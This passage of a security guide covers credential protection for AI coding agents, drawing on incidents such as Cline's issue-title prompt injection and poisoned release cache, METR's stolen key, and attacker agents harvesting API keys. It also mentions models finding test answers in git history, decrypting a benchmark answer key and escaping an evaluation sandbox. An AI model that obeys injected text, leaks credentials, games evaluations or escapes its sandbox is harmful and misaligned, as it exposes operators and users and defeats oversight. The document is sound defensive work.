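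Attackers used hundreds of the fake AWS keys, some within hours, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Moore saw signs that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. In some cases, the provider had rejected the request before running the model, so he thinks somebody was copying the data as it arrived. He also concluded that some resellers recorded prompts and passed them to people who then tried the credentials.

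The experiment means that a company should replace a real password that has entered a prompt, even if the agent never repeated it. It doesn't give a leak rate for model companies in general, and Moore recommends going directly to a major provider if a company can't run the model on its own hardware.

An operator can scan files, logs and messages for passwords before the agent receives them, but scanners miss some. Revoking old keys found in the repository and keeping login headers out of logs are more reliable.

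### Clinejection: a cache shared with the release job

The repository agent's publishing token is in a separate release job. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a similar arrangement, but its two jobs shared a cache.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent to its GitHub project to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Cline had limited the job's GitHub permissions to reading the code and writing to issues. According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, the only secret the job exposed directly was the key for calling Claude. The tokens for publishing Cline's software were in a nightly release job.

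In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains how the two jobs were connected. On GitHub, all jobs that run on a project's main branch can reach the same cache, even if nobody has set them up to use it. An attacker who took control of the issue agent could plant hostile files in the cache. The release job would load those files on its next run, and the files could then take the publishing tokens.

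Willison (2026) notes that both jobs used the same name for their stored packages. A different name would not have protected the release job, because code in the first job could write to the cache under any name.

Cline's separate tokens for nightly releases didn't limit the damage either. Two of the registries Cline used tie a token to the publisher, so it works for all of that publisher's products. On the third, npm, Cline published its nightly and ordinary versions as one package. A token from the nightly job could therefore publish the version most people install.

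Khan demonstrated only the first step of this attack. On a copy of the project, with his own API key, he used an issue title to make Claude run code of his choice, and every attempt succeeded. He inferred the later steps from Cline's public configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he has since stressed that he did not test the attack on Cline's own repository.

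Someone else apparently attacked the real project. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February 2026, which matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool he had published. He couldn't establish whether the intruder had come in through the issue agent.

Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January, but several messages to Cline got no useful answer. He made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check its work didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old ones.

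On 17 February, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current version for about eight hours. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Okta had tested. Cline compared the files and found that its own program was unchanged. Whoever used the token could have published a credential stealer instead.

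Cline has confirmed the flaw, the shared cache, the failed revocation and the unauthorised release. It presents the issue agent as the way in, but doesn't name the intruder or give evidence of how they got the token. Khan, who found the flaw, only presumes that the intruder used it. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody has publicly proved it.

Cline's most useful repair was to stop using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm token with a temporary identity for each release, so a stolen token would no longer work a week later. Hostile code in the release job could still publish during the run, as in the TanStack attack. Cline now checks that a revoked credential has stopped working, instead of relying on a management page.

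One compromised agent can also expose others in the same cloud account. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a single prompt could make an agent on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, get temporary credentials from the metadata service. The default role had such broad permissions that these credentials also worked on other agents in the same account and region. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, an attacker could read those agents' source code and stored conversations.

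AWS moved AgentCore to the newer version of the metadata service by February 2026 but didn't fix the excessive permissions until September. During that time, an operator could have removed every stored secret from an agent without realising that its role still gave access to other agents. Giving each agent its own role, limited to its own data, prevents access to the other agents even if its credentials leak.

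### One user's agent with another user's credentials

A broker can keep a credential out of the sandbox and still use it for the wrong person. For example, Bob might work in Notion using the credential in Alice's vault. In April 2026, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* found no built-in protection against this in Managed Agents.

Anthropic's console warned users about the sharing when they saved a credential, but anyone who missed the warning could give colleagues far more access than intended.

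Isolation doesn't help here, because the sandbox and the vault are working as designed. Notion's access rules don't help either, because Notion receives Alice's token and allows whatever Alice may do. In a larger company, an engineer could read personnel records this way, through the vault of someone in human resources.

The reviewer recommends letting only administrators use the console and has released a separate program for everyone else. The program identifies each person through the company's login system and lets them connect their own accounts. When it starts a session, it selects that person's vault.

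Such a program needs an API key for the whole workspace, so it could itself become a confused deputy. It must take the user's identity from the login system and never from the text of a request, which could name somebody else. Separate workspaces for departments that shouldn't share data would limit the effect of a mistake. The review also found that a vault couldn't narrow an OAuth token's permissions, so the permissions have to be narrow when the user approves the token.

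Managed Agents was in public beta at the time, and Anthropic may have changed this since. A company can check by creating two test users and trying to start a session for one of them with the other's vault.

### The broker as a target

A broker holds credentials that would otherwise be spread over many sandboxes. It keeps these secrets in memory and, like other software, has dependencies and needs updates. LiteLLM, which many companies use as their broker for model requests, had two package compromises in 2026.

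On 24 March, an attacker uploaded malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM still asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their version. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI had deleted the files by then.

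The first version had malicious code in the gateway program itself. The second also contained the start-up file that Willison analysed. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. On a gateway, those variables could include keys for every model company its users call.

LiteLLM's build jobs ran Trivy, the security scanner that attackers had compromised five days earlier, and LiteLLM believes the attack began there. The compromised scanner probably gave attackers the credentials for publishing the gateway, which put the gateway's users at risk. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because it used pinned versions.

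The Docker image did not protect operators in the second attack. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and to the registries for its container images. Checking the signature would not have exposed the problem, because a valid signature shows that a file came from the company's pipeline, and this one did. LiteLLM had rebuilt that pipeline after March with isolated environments and stricter release controls. The company contained the October attack the same day, so an operator who waited a day or two before updating would have avoided both attacks.

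Attackers also break into gateways that are already running. Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet and that an attacker had probably entered through known flaws. The attacker read the credentials in the gateway's environment, including the details for connecting to its database, and used those details to copy the gateway's records of models and access keys.

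In another case, Microsoft found that an attacker had altered RAGFlow, a system for searching documents with a language model. The altered program captured each new model key as a user entered it. The attacker would also capture a replacement key entered on such a server, so the operator has to rebuild the server before entering one.

Amazon has evidence that attackers are automating the search for gateways. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that the company's decoy servers, which looked like services for reaching language models, captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests contained records of the agents' operations.

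In the largest operation, agents stole model keys and used them to pay for further searching, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents looked for exposed AI applications, took the keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. Cybernews writes that Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November, but Moses gives that date only as the end of the period when the decoys captured requests.

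The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily breach them all. It also couldn't verify every result the agents claimed, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The same article says the agents preferred gateways because a single gateway can hold keys for several model companies. Some attacks relied on basic mistakes, such as default administrator passwords and unfinished installations.

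Paying another company to store the keys moves the risk there. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026 (Infobae, *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Several attackers targeted the environment variables where customers keep their keys, and one platform, Northflank, told customers to assume that all of these variables had leaked. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group.

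Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. Somebody tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Heavy use of the second began after a week. If the owners had noticed the test requests, they would have had days to revoke the keys. The two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

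Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as carefully as their most sensitive stores of secrets. The gateway should require a login everywhere, and its management pages should not be open to the internet. Model providers' keys should be kept in a dedicated secret store instead of the gateway's environment. Each team should get its own key to the gateway, with a spending limit, so that nobody has to share the master key.

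The broker also needs its own egress control. An agent may need to visit many sites, but a broker only needs to contact the services whose credentials it holds. The malicious LiteLLM versions from March sent stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but didn't belong to the company. A gateway that could connect only to its model providers would not have delivered the data.

Despite these attacks, the keys are still safer in the broker than in the sandbox, because the broker runs only software that its operator chose, while the sandbox runs code from strangers every night. But the attacks are a reason to choose a small broker. The repository agent uses one model company and GitHub, so it doesn't need a gateway that connects to dozens of services.

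### Are narrow permissions enough?

An operator could avoid the broker, the traffic interception and the private certificate authority by leaving the token in the sandbox and limiting what it permits. If the token can only read one repository, a thief gains little from it.

Anthropic considered narrowing the token's scope for Managed Agents but decided against relying on it, because this assumes that the operator knows what Claude can't do with a narrow token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

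Some evidence supports the objection. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test. In another test, a model recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Cline's issue agent was granted few permissions, but its job could also write to a cache, which nobody had thought of as a permission. One of the two stolen keys that Wiz tracked was restricted, but a single address still made more than a million successful calls with it in 13 hours.

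However, the same objection applies to brokers, because an operator who writes a rule allowing certain requests also assumes something about what the agent can do with them. Moving the token out of the sandbox prevents only theft, while narrow permissions also limit misuse, even if an attacker takes over the broker.

Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on narrow permissions alone, but it doesn't justify skipping them. A credential that can change or publish something needs both narrow permissions and a broker. A broker adds very little for a token that can only read a public repository, so leaving that token in the sandbox is reasonable.

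For credentials between these extremes, the operator should try to list everything each one permits. This is fairly easy for a GitHub token that covers one repository. It is much harder for a cloud role, which may be able to create new keys or read another agent's data. The role's credentials should therefore stay outside the sandbox even after the operator narrows its permissions.

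## Limiting what a stolen credential is worth

Operators can't rule out theft, so they should also limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. They can narrow its permissions, shorten its lifetime, tie it to one holder, cap the spending it allows and prepare to revoke it quickly.

### The theft of METR's model key

In March 2026, an attacker stole a model API key from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) explains that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, through a web application that was supposed to require a Google login. An AI tool had written much of the application's code, and a bug in that code silently disabled the login, leaving the application open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its key, got it, and added an SSH key to the machine so they could return.

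The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages from their own large tests. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on this type of key.

Narrow permissions stopped the theft from being much worse. The stolen key worked only for publicly available models. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, under tighter control, and this researcher had no access to those keys. METR's investigation found that the attacker had compromised nothing else.

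A broader credential gives an attacker more to try. Columbus Post describes a case investigated by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in which attackers had a token for a whole account, linked to a compromised build system. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. Attackers also deliberately look for broad credentials. Cybernews reports that in one campaign Amazon uncovered, the operators told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access.

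### Lifetimes and spending limits

METR's attacker used an average of about $1,200 an hour over three weeks. At that rate, a token that expired after one hour, and that the attacker couldn't renew, would have limited the loss to about $1,200, or 0.2% of the total. But the attacker had SSH access to the machine, so if the machine could request a new token every hour, the attacker could too, until METR shut the machine down. Only the broker, outside the sandbox, should therefore be able to renew tokens.

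A thief can also spend much faster than METR's thief did. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose Google bill, normally about $180 a month, rose to $82,000 after their key was stolen. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on Jet Night, a service that sells access to AI models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers think it can only make a profit by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 model calls with a victim's keys in less than eight hours.

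| Theft | Duration | Cost | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key | Three weeks | About $600,000 | About $1,200 |
| The Mexican developers' key | Two days | $82,314 | About $1,700 |
| Keys supplied to Jet Night | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000 |

At the last rate, even a one-hour token could cost its owner more than $100,000. A spending cap limits the loss however fast the thief works. The repository agent does similar work every night, so its operator can set the cap slightly above the usual cost. If an attacker reaches the cap, the agent stops until the operator has dealt with the theft, and the company's packages are updated a few days late.

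The operator usually has to set this cap. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, blames large losses partly on AI services that let usage grow without limit by default. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, but an alert only helps if somebody responds, and there may be nobody to do so at night, when the repository agent runs. A spending alert may also miss the start of a theft. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. An alert for any use from an unfamiliar address would be more likely to catch these tests.

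### Five minutes from search to theft

Spending caps don't protect data, which an attacker can start taking within minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which let a program log in as itself instead of as a person. With one such secret, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets, five minutes after it started searching.

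According to Help Net Security, some of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help. Help Net Security links the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agent software in general.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Microsoft has since described another fast attack, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*. The attackers queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity, probably with the help of an AI framework.

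An hour is plenty of time for an attacker to use a stolen token. A one-hour lifetime limits how much they can take, but doesn't prevent the theft.

Short lifetimes work better against old leaks. The five minutes began when the agent started searching, not when somebody published the secret. A one-hour token would probably have expired before the agent found it. Some software can give application secrets short lifetimes too. Doppler's *Dynamic Secrets Azure Service Principal* describes a product that creates a new secret for each use, with a required time limit, and revokes it automatically at the end.

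### Exchanging a job's identity for a token

Workload identity removes the stored secret altogether. A job proves what it is, and receives a short-lived token in exchange. For a build job that needs cloud storage, the exchange works like this:

1. The job asks the build system for a signed statement of its identity. The statement names the repository, the branch and the workflow, as well as the service that should accept it, and it expires within minutes.
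2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature with the build system's public key. It also checks that the statement is current, is addressed to this provider and matches a rule that the company wrote beforehand, such as "only the release workflow on the main branch".
4. The provider returns temporary credentials with the permissions that the company attached to the rule.

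Someone who copies the repository gets no cloud credential, because it doesn't contain one. But the statement identifies only the job, so the provider can't tell which program inside the job requested it. A malicious package that controls the job can request a genuine statement and exchange it, as the agent-framework stealer tried to do. It can also take a statement the job has already received, as in the TanStack attack. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) says the same group used this method against packages from UiPath and Mistral AI.

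Cloud roles have the same weakness. Microsoft (2026) analysed npm packages whose names resembled those of genuine packages. Their install scripts could take the role credentials of the machine or container they ran in, then search AWS's secret store in at least 16 regions.

The company's rule should therefore accept as few jobs as possible, and only jobs that need a statement should be able to request one. GitHub makes requesting a statement a separate permission. The repository agent's job runs strangers' code every night, so it shouldn't have that permission. The release job needs it to publish without a stored token, but the company can split that job so that one part builds the software without the permission and the other only uploads the result. Packages used in the build then can't get a publishing token, although a malicious one could still alter the software before the upload.

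### Tokens that work only for their holder

A token issued through workload identity is usually still a bearer credential. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to tie a token to a key. The program creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and signs a short message called a proof with it when requesting a token. The authorisation server then links the token to the matching public key.

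The program then has to send a new proof with every request. The service that receives the request checks that:

- the signature on the proof is valid, and the key is the one linked to the token;
- the proof was made for this token, this web address and this type of request;
- the proof is recent, and the program hasn't used it before, if the service keeps a record of earlier ones.

A thief who finds only the token, for example in a gateway's log, can't make a new proof. An old proof from the same log would be of little use because it expires quickly and covers only one kind of request to one address.

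An older standard, RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS, in which the client and the service each present a certificate. The authorisation server records the fingerprint of the client's certificate with the token. When a client uses the token, the service checks the certificate on the connection against this fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match.

Binding a token to a key protects against theft only if the thief gets the token without the key. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) claims that bound tokens make token theft "a non-event", which is true only in that case. A program in the sandbox that uses a bound token normally has both the token and the key, in neighbouring files or in the same memory, so a malicious package can copy both.

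An attacker inside the sandbox can send requests with the agent's own token and key, which pass every check, so they may not need to copy anything. They could also use the key to sign proofs in advance for use elsewhere. DPoP lets a service block these pre-signed proofs by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just issued.

The broker should therefore hold both the key and the token. Binding then protects a token that leaks from the broker's logs, but not one held by a broker the attacker controls.

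The operator can't add binding to a service that doesn't check for it, and ordinary API keys don't have it. Some services can instead restrict a credential to certain network addresses, a restriction the token in Cloudflare's case lacked. This blocks most use from elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an attacker already working from the company's own cloud, as one did in a campaign described in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

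### The order of response

Suppose the repository agent's operator learns one morning that the agent installed a malicious package during the night. The operator should respond in this order:

1. Isolate the agent's machine and any other machine the package could have reached, and save a copy of their disks as evidence.
2. Revoke active sessions and tokens that services have already issued.
3. Replace the stored secrets.
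4. Look for keys, accounts and role assignments that the attacker created.

Isolation comes before revoking and replacing credentials because malicious code that is still running can steal the new secrets, or destroy files when somebody revokes its token. But isolation doesn't affect copies the attacker already has, so it should take only minutes, and a second person can prepare the revocations meanwhile. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours, until the credentials were revoked.

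Operators easily forget to revoke tokens from earlier logins, which may keep working after a secret has changed. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. With those services, the operator may have to wait for the token to expire, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short. For a cloud role, the operator can usually deny access to every session that began before a certain time.

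Before replacing a secret, the operator needs to know which programs use it, or the change may break them. A good inventory lists these programs. The operator should first replace credentials that can create or read others. Otherwise the attacker can use one that still works to get the replacements, as probably happened to Trivy.

In mid-May 2026, an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft's GitHub build jobs to publish malicious Python packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft removed the packages but seems never to have replaced the secrets. About a month later, according to outside researchers, the same attacker used those secrets to compromise 73 Microsoft repositories. GitHub disabled all 73, which broke other companies' build jobs that relied on them. Microsoft confirmed removing some repositories during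 an investigation, but TechRadar doesn't quote it on the cause.

Revoking the wrong credential can be worse than a delay, because the owner stops looking for the exposed one. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and about a week later somebody used the token it should have deleted to publish an unauthorised release. After each revocation, the operator should make a harmless request with the exposed credential, from a clean machine, and confirm that the service refuses it.

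The last step matters because an attacker can use a stolen credential to create another way in. If METR had replaced only its model key, the attacker's SSH key would still have given access to the researcher's machine. METR stopped the machine, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also brought in an outside security firm to look for further damage. Google's researchers found that attackers had created extra accounts in their victims' systems, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

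A supplier may be unable to do this review for its customers. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes how attackers compromised application identities connected to ConnectWise, which sells cloud backup, and tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Microsoft found that credentials had been added and permissions changed in some of these systems. ConnectWise disabled its own connections, but it couldn't tell what the attackers had left behind in each customer's account, so customers had to check for themselves.

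The review should begin at the earliest time the theft could have happened, not when somebody noticed it. The operator has to treat any unexplained key as another stolen credential, revoke it and check what was created with it. For the repository agent, this means looking for new access keys on GitHub, new roles in the cloud account and new publishers at the package registry, and checking every version the company has released since the malicious package arrived.

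## Matching measures to routes and testing the result

A broker on another machine is the only measure in the table below that blocks theft by all four routes, but it protects only the credentials it holds. Operators need a combination of measures to protect their other credentials. In the table, "blocks" means a measure stops the theft of any credential it covers, if the operator sets it up correctly. "Hinders" means it makes theft harder or less rewarding.

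| Measure | Prompt injection | Malicious dependencies | Process memory | Container escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File boundaries | Blocks, for the files they cover | Blocks, for the files they cover | No effect: the copy is in memory | No effect: an administrator on the host can ignore them |
| Egress control | Hinders: approved services can carry secrets | Hinders: approved services can carry secrets | Hinders: secrets can leave in a build log | Hinders: an attacker can turn off rules on the host |
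| Broker on another machine | Blocks: the agent has only a placeholder | Blocks: the package finds only a placeholder | Blocks: the credential is in another machine's memory | Blocks: the credential isn't on the host |
| Process separation | Blocks, if only another process has the credential | Blocks, if only another process has the credential | Blocks, unless the attacker gets administrator rights | No effect: an administrator on the host can read every process |
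| Stronger sandbox | No effect on credentials inside | No effect on credentials inside | No effect on credentials inside | Blocks escapes through a shared kernel |
| Package controls | No effect: the text needs no package | Block it, if somebody finds the code in time | Hinder: pins stop moved tags | Hinder: fewer hostile packages get in |
| Scoped short-lived tokens | Hinder: the thief can do less, for less time | Hinder: code left running may request more | Hinder: a stolen token works until it expires | Hinder: the host may be able to request more |

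Anthropic's deployment guide also recommends layering several of these measures and says that the right combination depends on the threat model. A practical way to choose is to take one credential at a time and check that every column has at least one "blocks" that applies to it. For example, a file boundary around the repository agent's .env file does not protect the copy of the database password in the tests' memory.

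This check also finds gaps in careful designs. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a four-layer defence for coding agents. The defence starts by removing inherited credentials from the environment, but the document acknowledges that an injected instruction can still make the agent read a secret stored in the project folder.

### Four set-ups for the repository agent

The repository agent's five credentials and the four theft routes make 20 combinations. Counting how many stay open under different set-ups gives a rough idea of how much each measure contributes.

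- Set-up A has no sandbox. The harness, the agent's commands and the tests share one user account on the build machine.
- Set-up B puts all of these in a container. The operator passes the secrets in and leaves the network open, including the metadata service.
- Set-up C keeps the container but moves the model key, the GitHub token and the cloud role to a broker on the same host. The sandbox can contact only listed addresses.
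- Set-up D uses a microVM and a broker on another machine, with one-hour tokens for GitHub and one storage folder. The agent can only read from GitHub, and a programmer approves each change before it enters the repository. The release job has its own cache.

The count is an illustration, and it depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker succeeds at the start of each route. The model obeys the injected text, the malicious package runs, and the container runtime or the sandbox's kernel has a flaw that the attacker can exploit.
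- A combination is open to theft if the attacker can read the credential, even if egress control might stop it from leaving.
- A combination is open to misuse if the attacker can do harm with the credential's authority, whether or not they can read it.
- The database password stays in the sandbox. In set-up D, it opens only a database of made-up data.
- The build runner and the release job use the agent's host in all four set-ups. In A, B and C, the release job also loads a cache that the agent's job can change.
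- In set-up D, the host has no cloud role, and the programmer rejects every hostile change.

The table gives the number of routes, out of four, by which an attacker could steal each credential.

| Credential | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GitHub token | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Database password | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud role | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Package-publishing token | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
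| **Total open to theft (of 20)** | **20** | **20** | **11** | **4** |
| **Total open to misuse (of 20)** | **20** | **20** | **20** | **16** |

The container in set-up B blocks none of the routes, because the operator has put the credentials inside it. It would still protect other files on the host.

Set-up D closes seven combinations that C leaves open. Separate caches and approved changes close three by keeping hostile code out of the release job unless it escapes the container. Moving the broker closes two more, because an escape no longer exposes the model key or the cloud role. An escape would still expose the build runner's GitHub token and the release job, which are both on the host. The microVM closes these last two combinations by keeping the attacker off the host.

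The one-hour tokens don't change the count, but they would limit the damage if somebody broke into the broker.

Misuse falls much less, from 20 to 16, because the agent still has to use its credentials. Set-up D prevents misuse only of the publishing token, but narrow permissions limit the harm an attacker could do with the other four credentials. In set-up A, an attacker could publish malicious software to the company's customers.

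Set-up D's result also depends heavily on the programmer. If a hostile change to the release script gets through review, all four routes expose the publishing token again, and theft rises to 8 and misuse to 20. A flaw in the hypervisor would do less harm by this count, raising theft from 4 to 6.

### What Kenney and colleagues tested

The count is correct only if each measure works as designed. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for macOS, notes that security depends on the implementation as well as the technology. An operator therefore has to test the finished system.

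Kenney and colleagues tested their company's credential vault with two experiments in September 2026. In each, code in the sandbox could use a single outside service through the vault. The researchers decided what result each probe in a fixed set should give, then ran the probes, which included searching the environment and 12 common file locations for credentials. All 16 gave the expected security result.

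The design used a positive control, which should work, and negative controls, which should not. The positive control was a request to GitHub that needed the credential. For the negative controls, the researchers sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. They also sent a request to OpenAI's API, whose response showed that it had received no login.

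Without the positive control, a sandbox with no network access would have passed, and so would a vault that never added a credential to anything. Without the negative controls, a vault that sent the credential to every website would have passed.

One experiment's positive control failed because the vault's connector for FRED, an American economic data service, was misconfigured. The connector put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the request URL, so FRED rejected the request. No credential leaked. The researchers scored function separately from security, so the failure didn't lower their security score of 16 out of 16.

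But the failure weakens that experiment's negative controls. The echo services might have received no credential because the vault wasn't sending one properly. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, because its positive control worked.

The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Before | After |
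|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Prompt injection hidden in content | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the authors' judgements, and none of the 16 probes involved prompt injection. The paper's claim that injection and over-privileged connectors improved least doesn't match its own figures, since the injection score fell by 13 points and the misconfiguration score by only 3. Injection and over-privileged connectors do have the two highest remaining scores, because a vault doesn't prevent misuse.

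The authors tested their own product with a few probes they chose themselves. They didn't test redirects, OAuth token renewal, or an attack on a service that is allowed to receive the credential. They searched for known credential formats and could have missed others. They recommend an independent penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in.

### A test plan with canary credentials

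*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a test suite that an operator could use as a model. Tracekit Box is an open-source sandbox that runs each agent job in a microVM, with a broker on the host. The suite's 13 main checks take less than 30 seconds and run whenever the developers submit a code change.

Several of the checks pair an action that must succeed with one that must be blocked. The sandbox must be able to install a package from PyPI, but a request to an unlisted site must fail unless a person approves it. The broker must deliver the real credential to the approved service in the approved header, but block the placeholder if a program puts it in a different header.

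Each check covers only one example. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found nine flaws in Tracekit Box, six of them in the broker's proxy. The most serious could have let a malformed request carry a real credential to the wrong site. Ghosh reports that all nine now have fixes. A company that writes its own broker should fuzz it too.

The repository agent's operator can write similar checks using canary credentials. The tests should run on a copy of the system that has no real secrets. Every credential in a test can be a canary, whereas in production a planted canary reveals a theft only if the thief happens to pick it, as Chauhan and Revankar calculated.

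Each place a credential could be should have a different canary. Chen and colleagues supplied separate canaries through environment variables, configuration files and the arguments given to a skill.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test that creates random canaries for each task and searches nine output channels for them. The paper claims that agents can't tell these from real credentials by appearance, but each one starts with "CANARY". Copying the format of real credentials is safer.

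A search for the canary's exact text also misses altered copies. Some canaries should therefore be credentials for an empty account that raises an alarm at any login attempt.

| Route | Test | Pass condition | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Give the agent release notes that ask it to report a canary, and repeat with many different notes | No canary appears in its output or at an outside service | The agent completes a normal update; the test catches a canary leaked on purpose |
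| Malicious dependencies | Install a harmless package that looks for credentials and contacts the metadata service | It finds only placeholders and the test database's password, and the metadata service doesn't answer | The package runs; the metadata service answers a machine that should have access |
| Process memory | Try to inspect the harness and the broker from the sandbox, and search crash dumps and snapshots | The system refuses, and the search finds no canary | The search finds a canary in a dump made for the test |
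| Container escape | Log in to the host as an administrator and search its files and memory | The search finds no canary for the agent's brokered credentials | The search finds a marker placed on the host |

The last test assumes an escape has already happened, so the operator doesn't need a working attack to find out what an escaped attacker could steal.

To test for misuse, the operator can also request a forbidden operation from the broker, such as deleting a branch, and confirm that the broker rejects it but still allows a permitted one. To test for shared files, the operator can put a harmless marker file in the agent's cache and check that the release job never loads it.

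A configuration change can undo a protection that passed its test last month, so the quick checks should run often. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that probes its own sandbox at every start and won't run if a probe gets through. The repository agent's job could do the same each night.

Fixed checks cover only the escape routes their author thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends instructing capable models to try to escape production sandboxes, and also attacking supporting services. It cites a case in which OpenAI's internal models escaped an evaluation sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy. If the repository agent downloads packages through an internal mirror, that mirror needs testing too.

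*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides an open benchmark for this kind of test and reports that language models could exploit flaws the researchers had added. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet tested Tracekit Box with a capable agent trying to get out.

### How much a clean result proves

A firewall rule normally treats the same request the same way every time, so one test is enough to check how it handles that request. A model may refuse an injected instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so testing it takes many trials. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle login credentials on simulated web pages, uses repeatable scenarios but allows for a model responding differently to the same scenario.

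For *n* independent trials with failure rate *p*, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, testers usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence.

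| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a 0.1% limit requires 2,995 clean trials. The repository agent runs once a night, so its operator would need more than eight years to collect that many from ordinary runs. The only realistic way to collect them is to run many test copies at once.

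If a trial fails, the operator should fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

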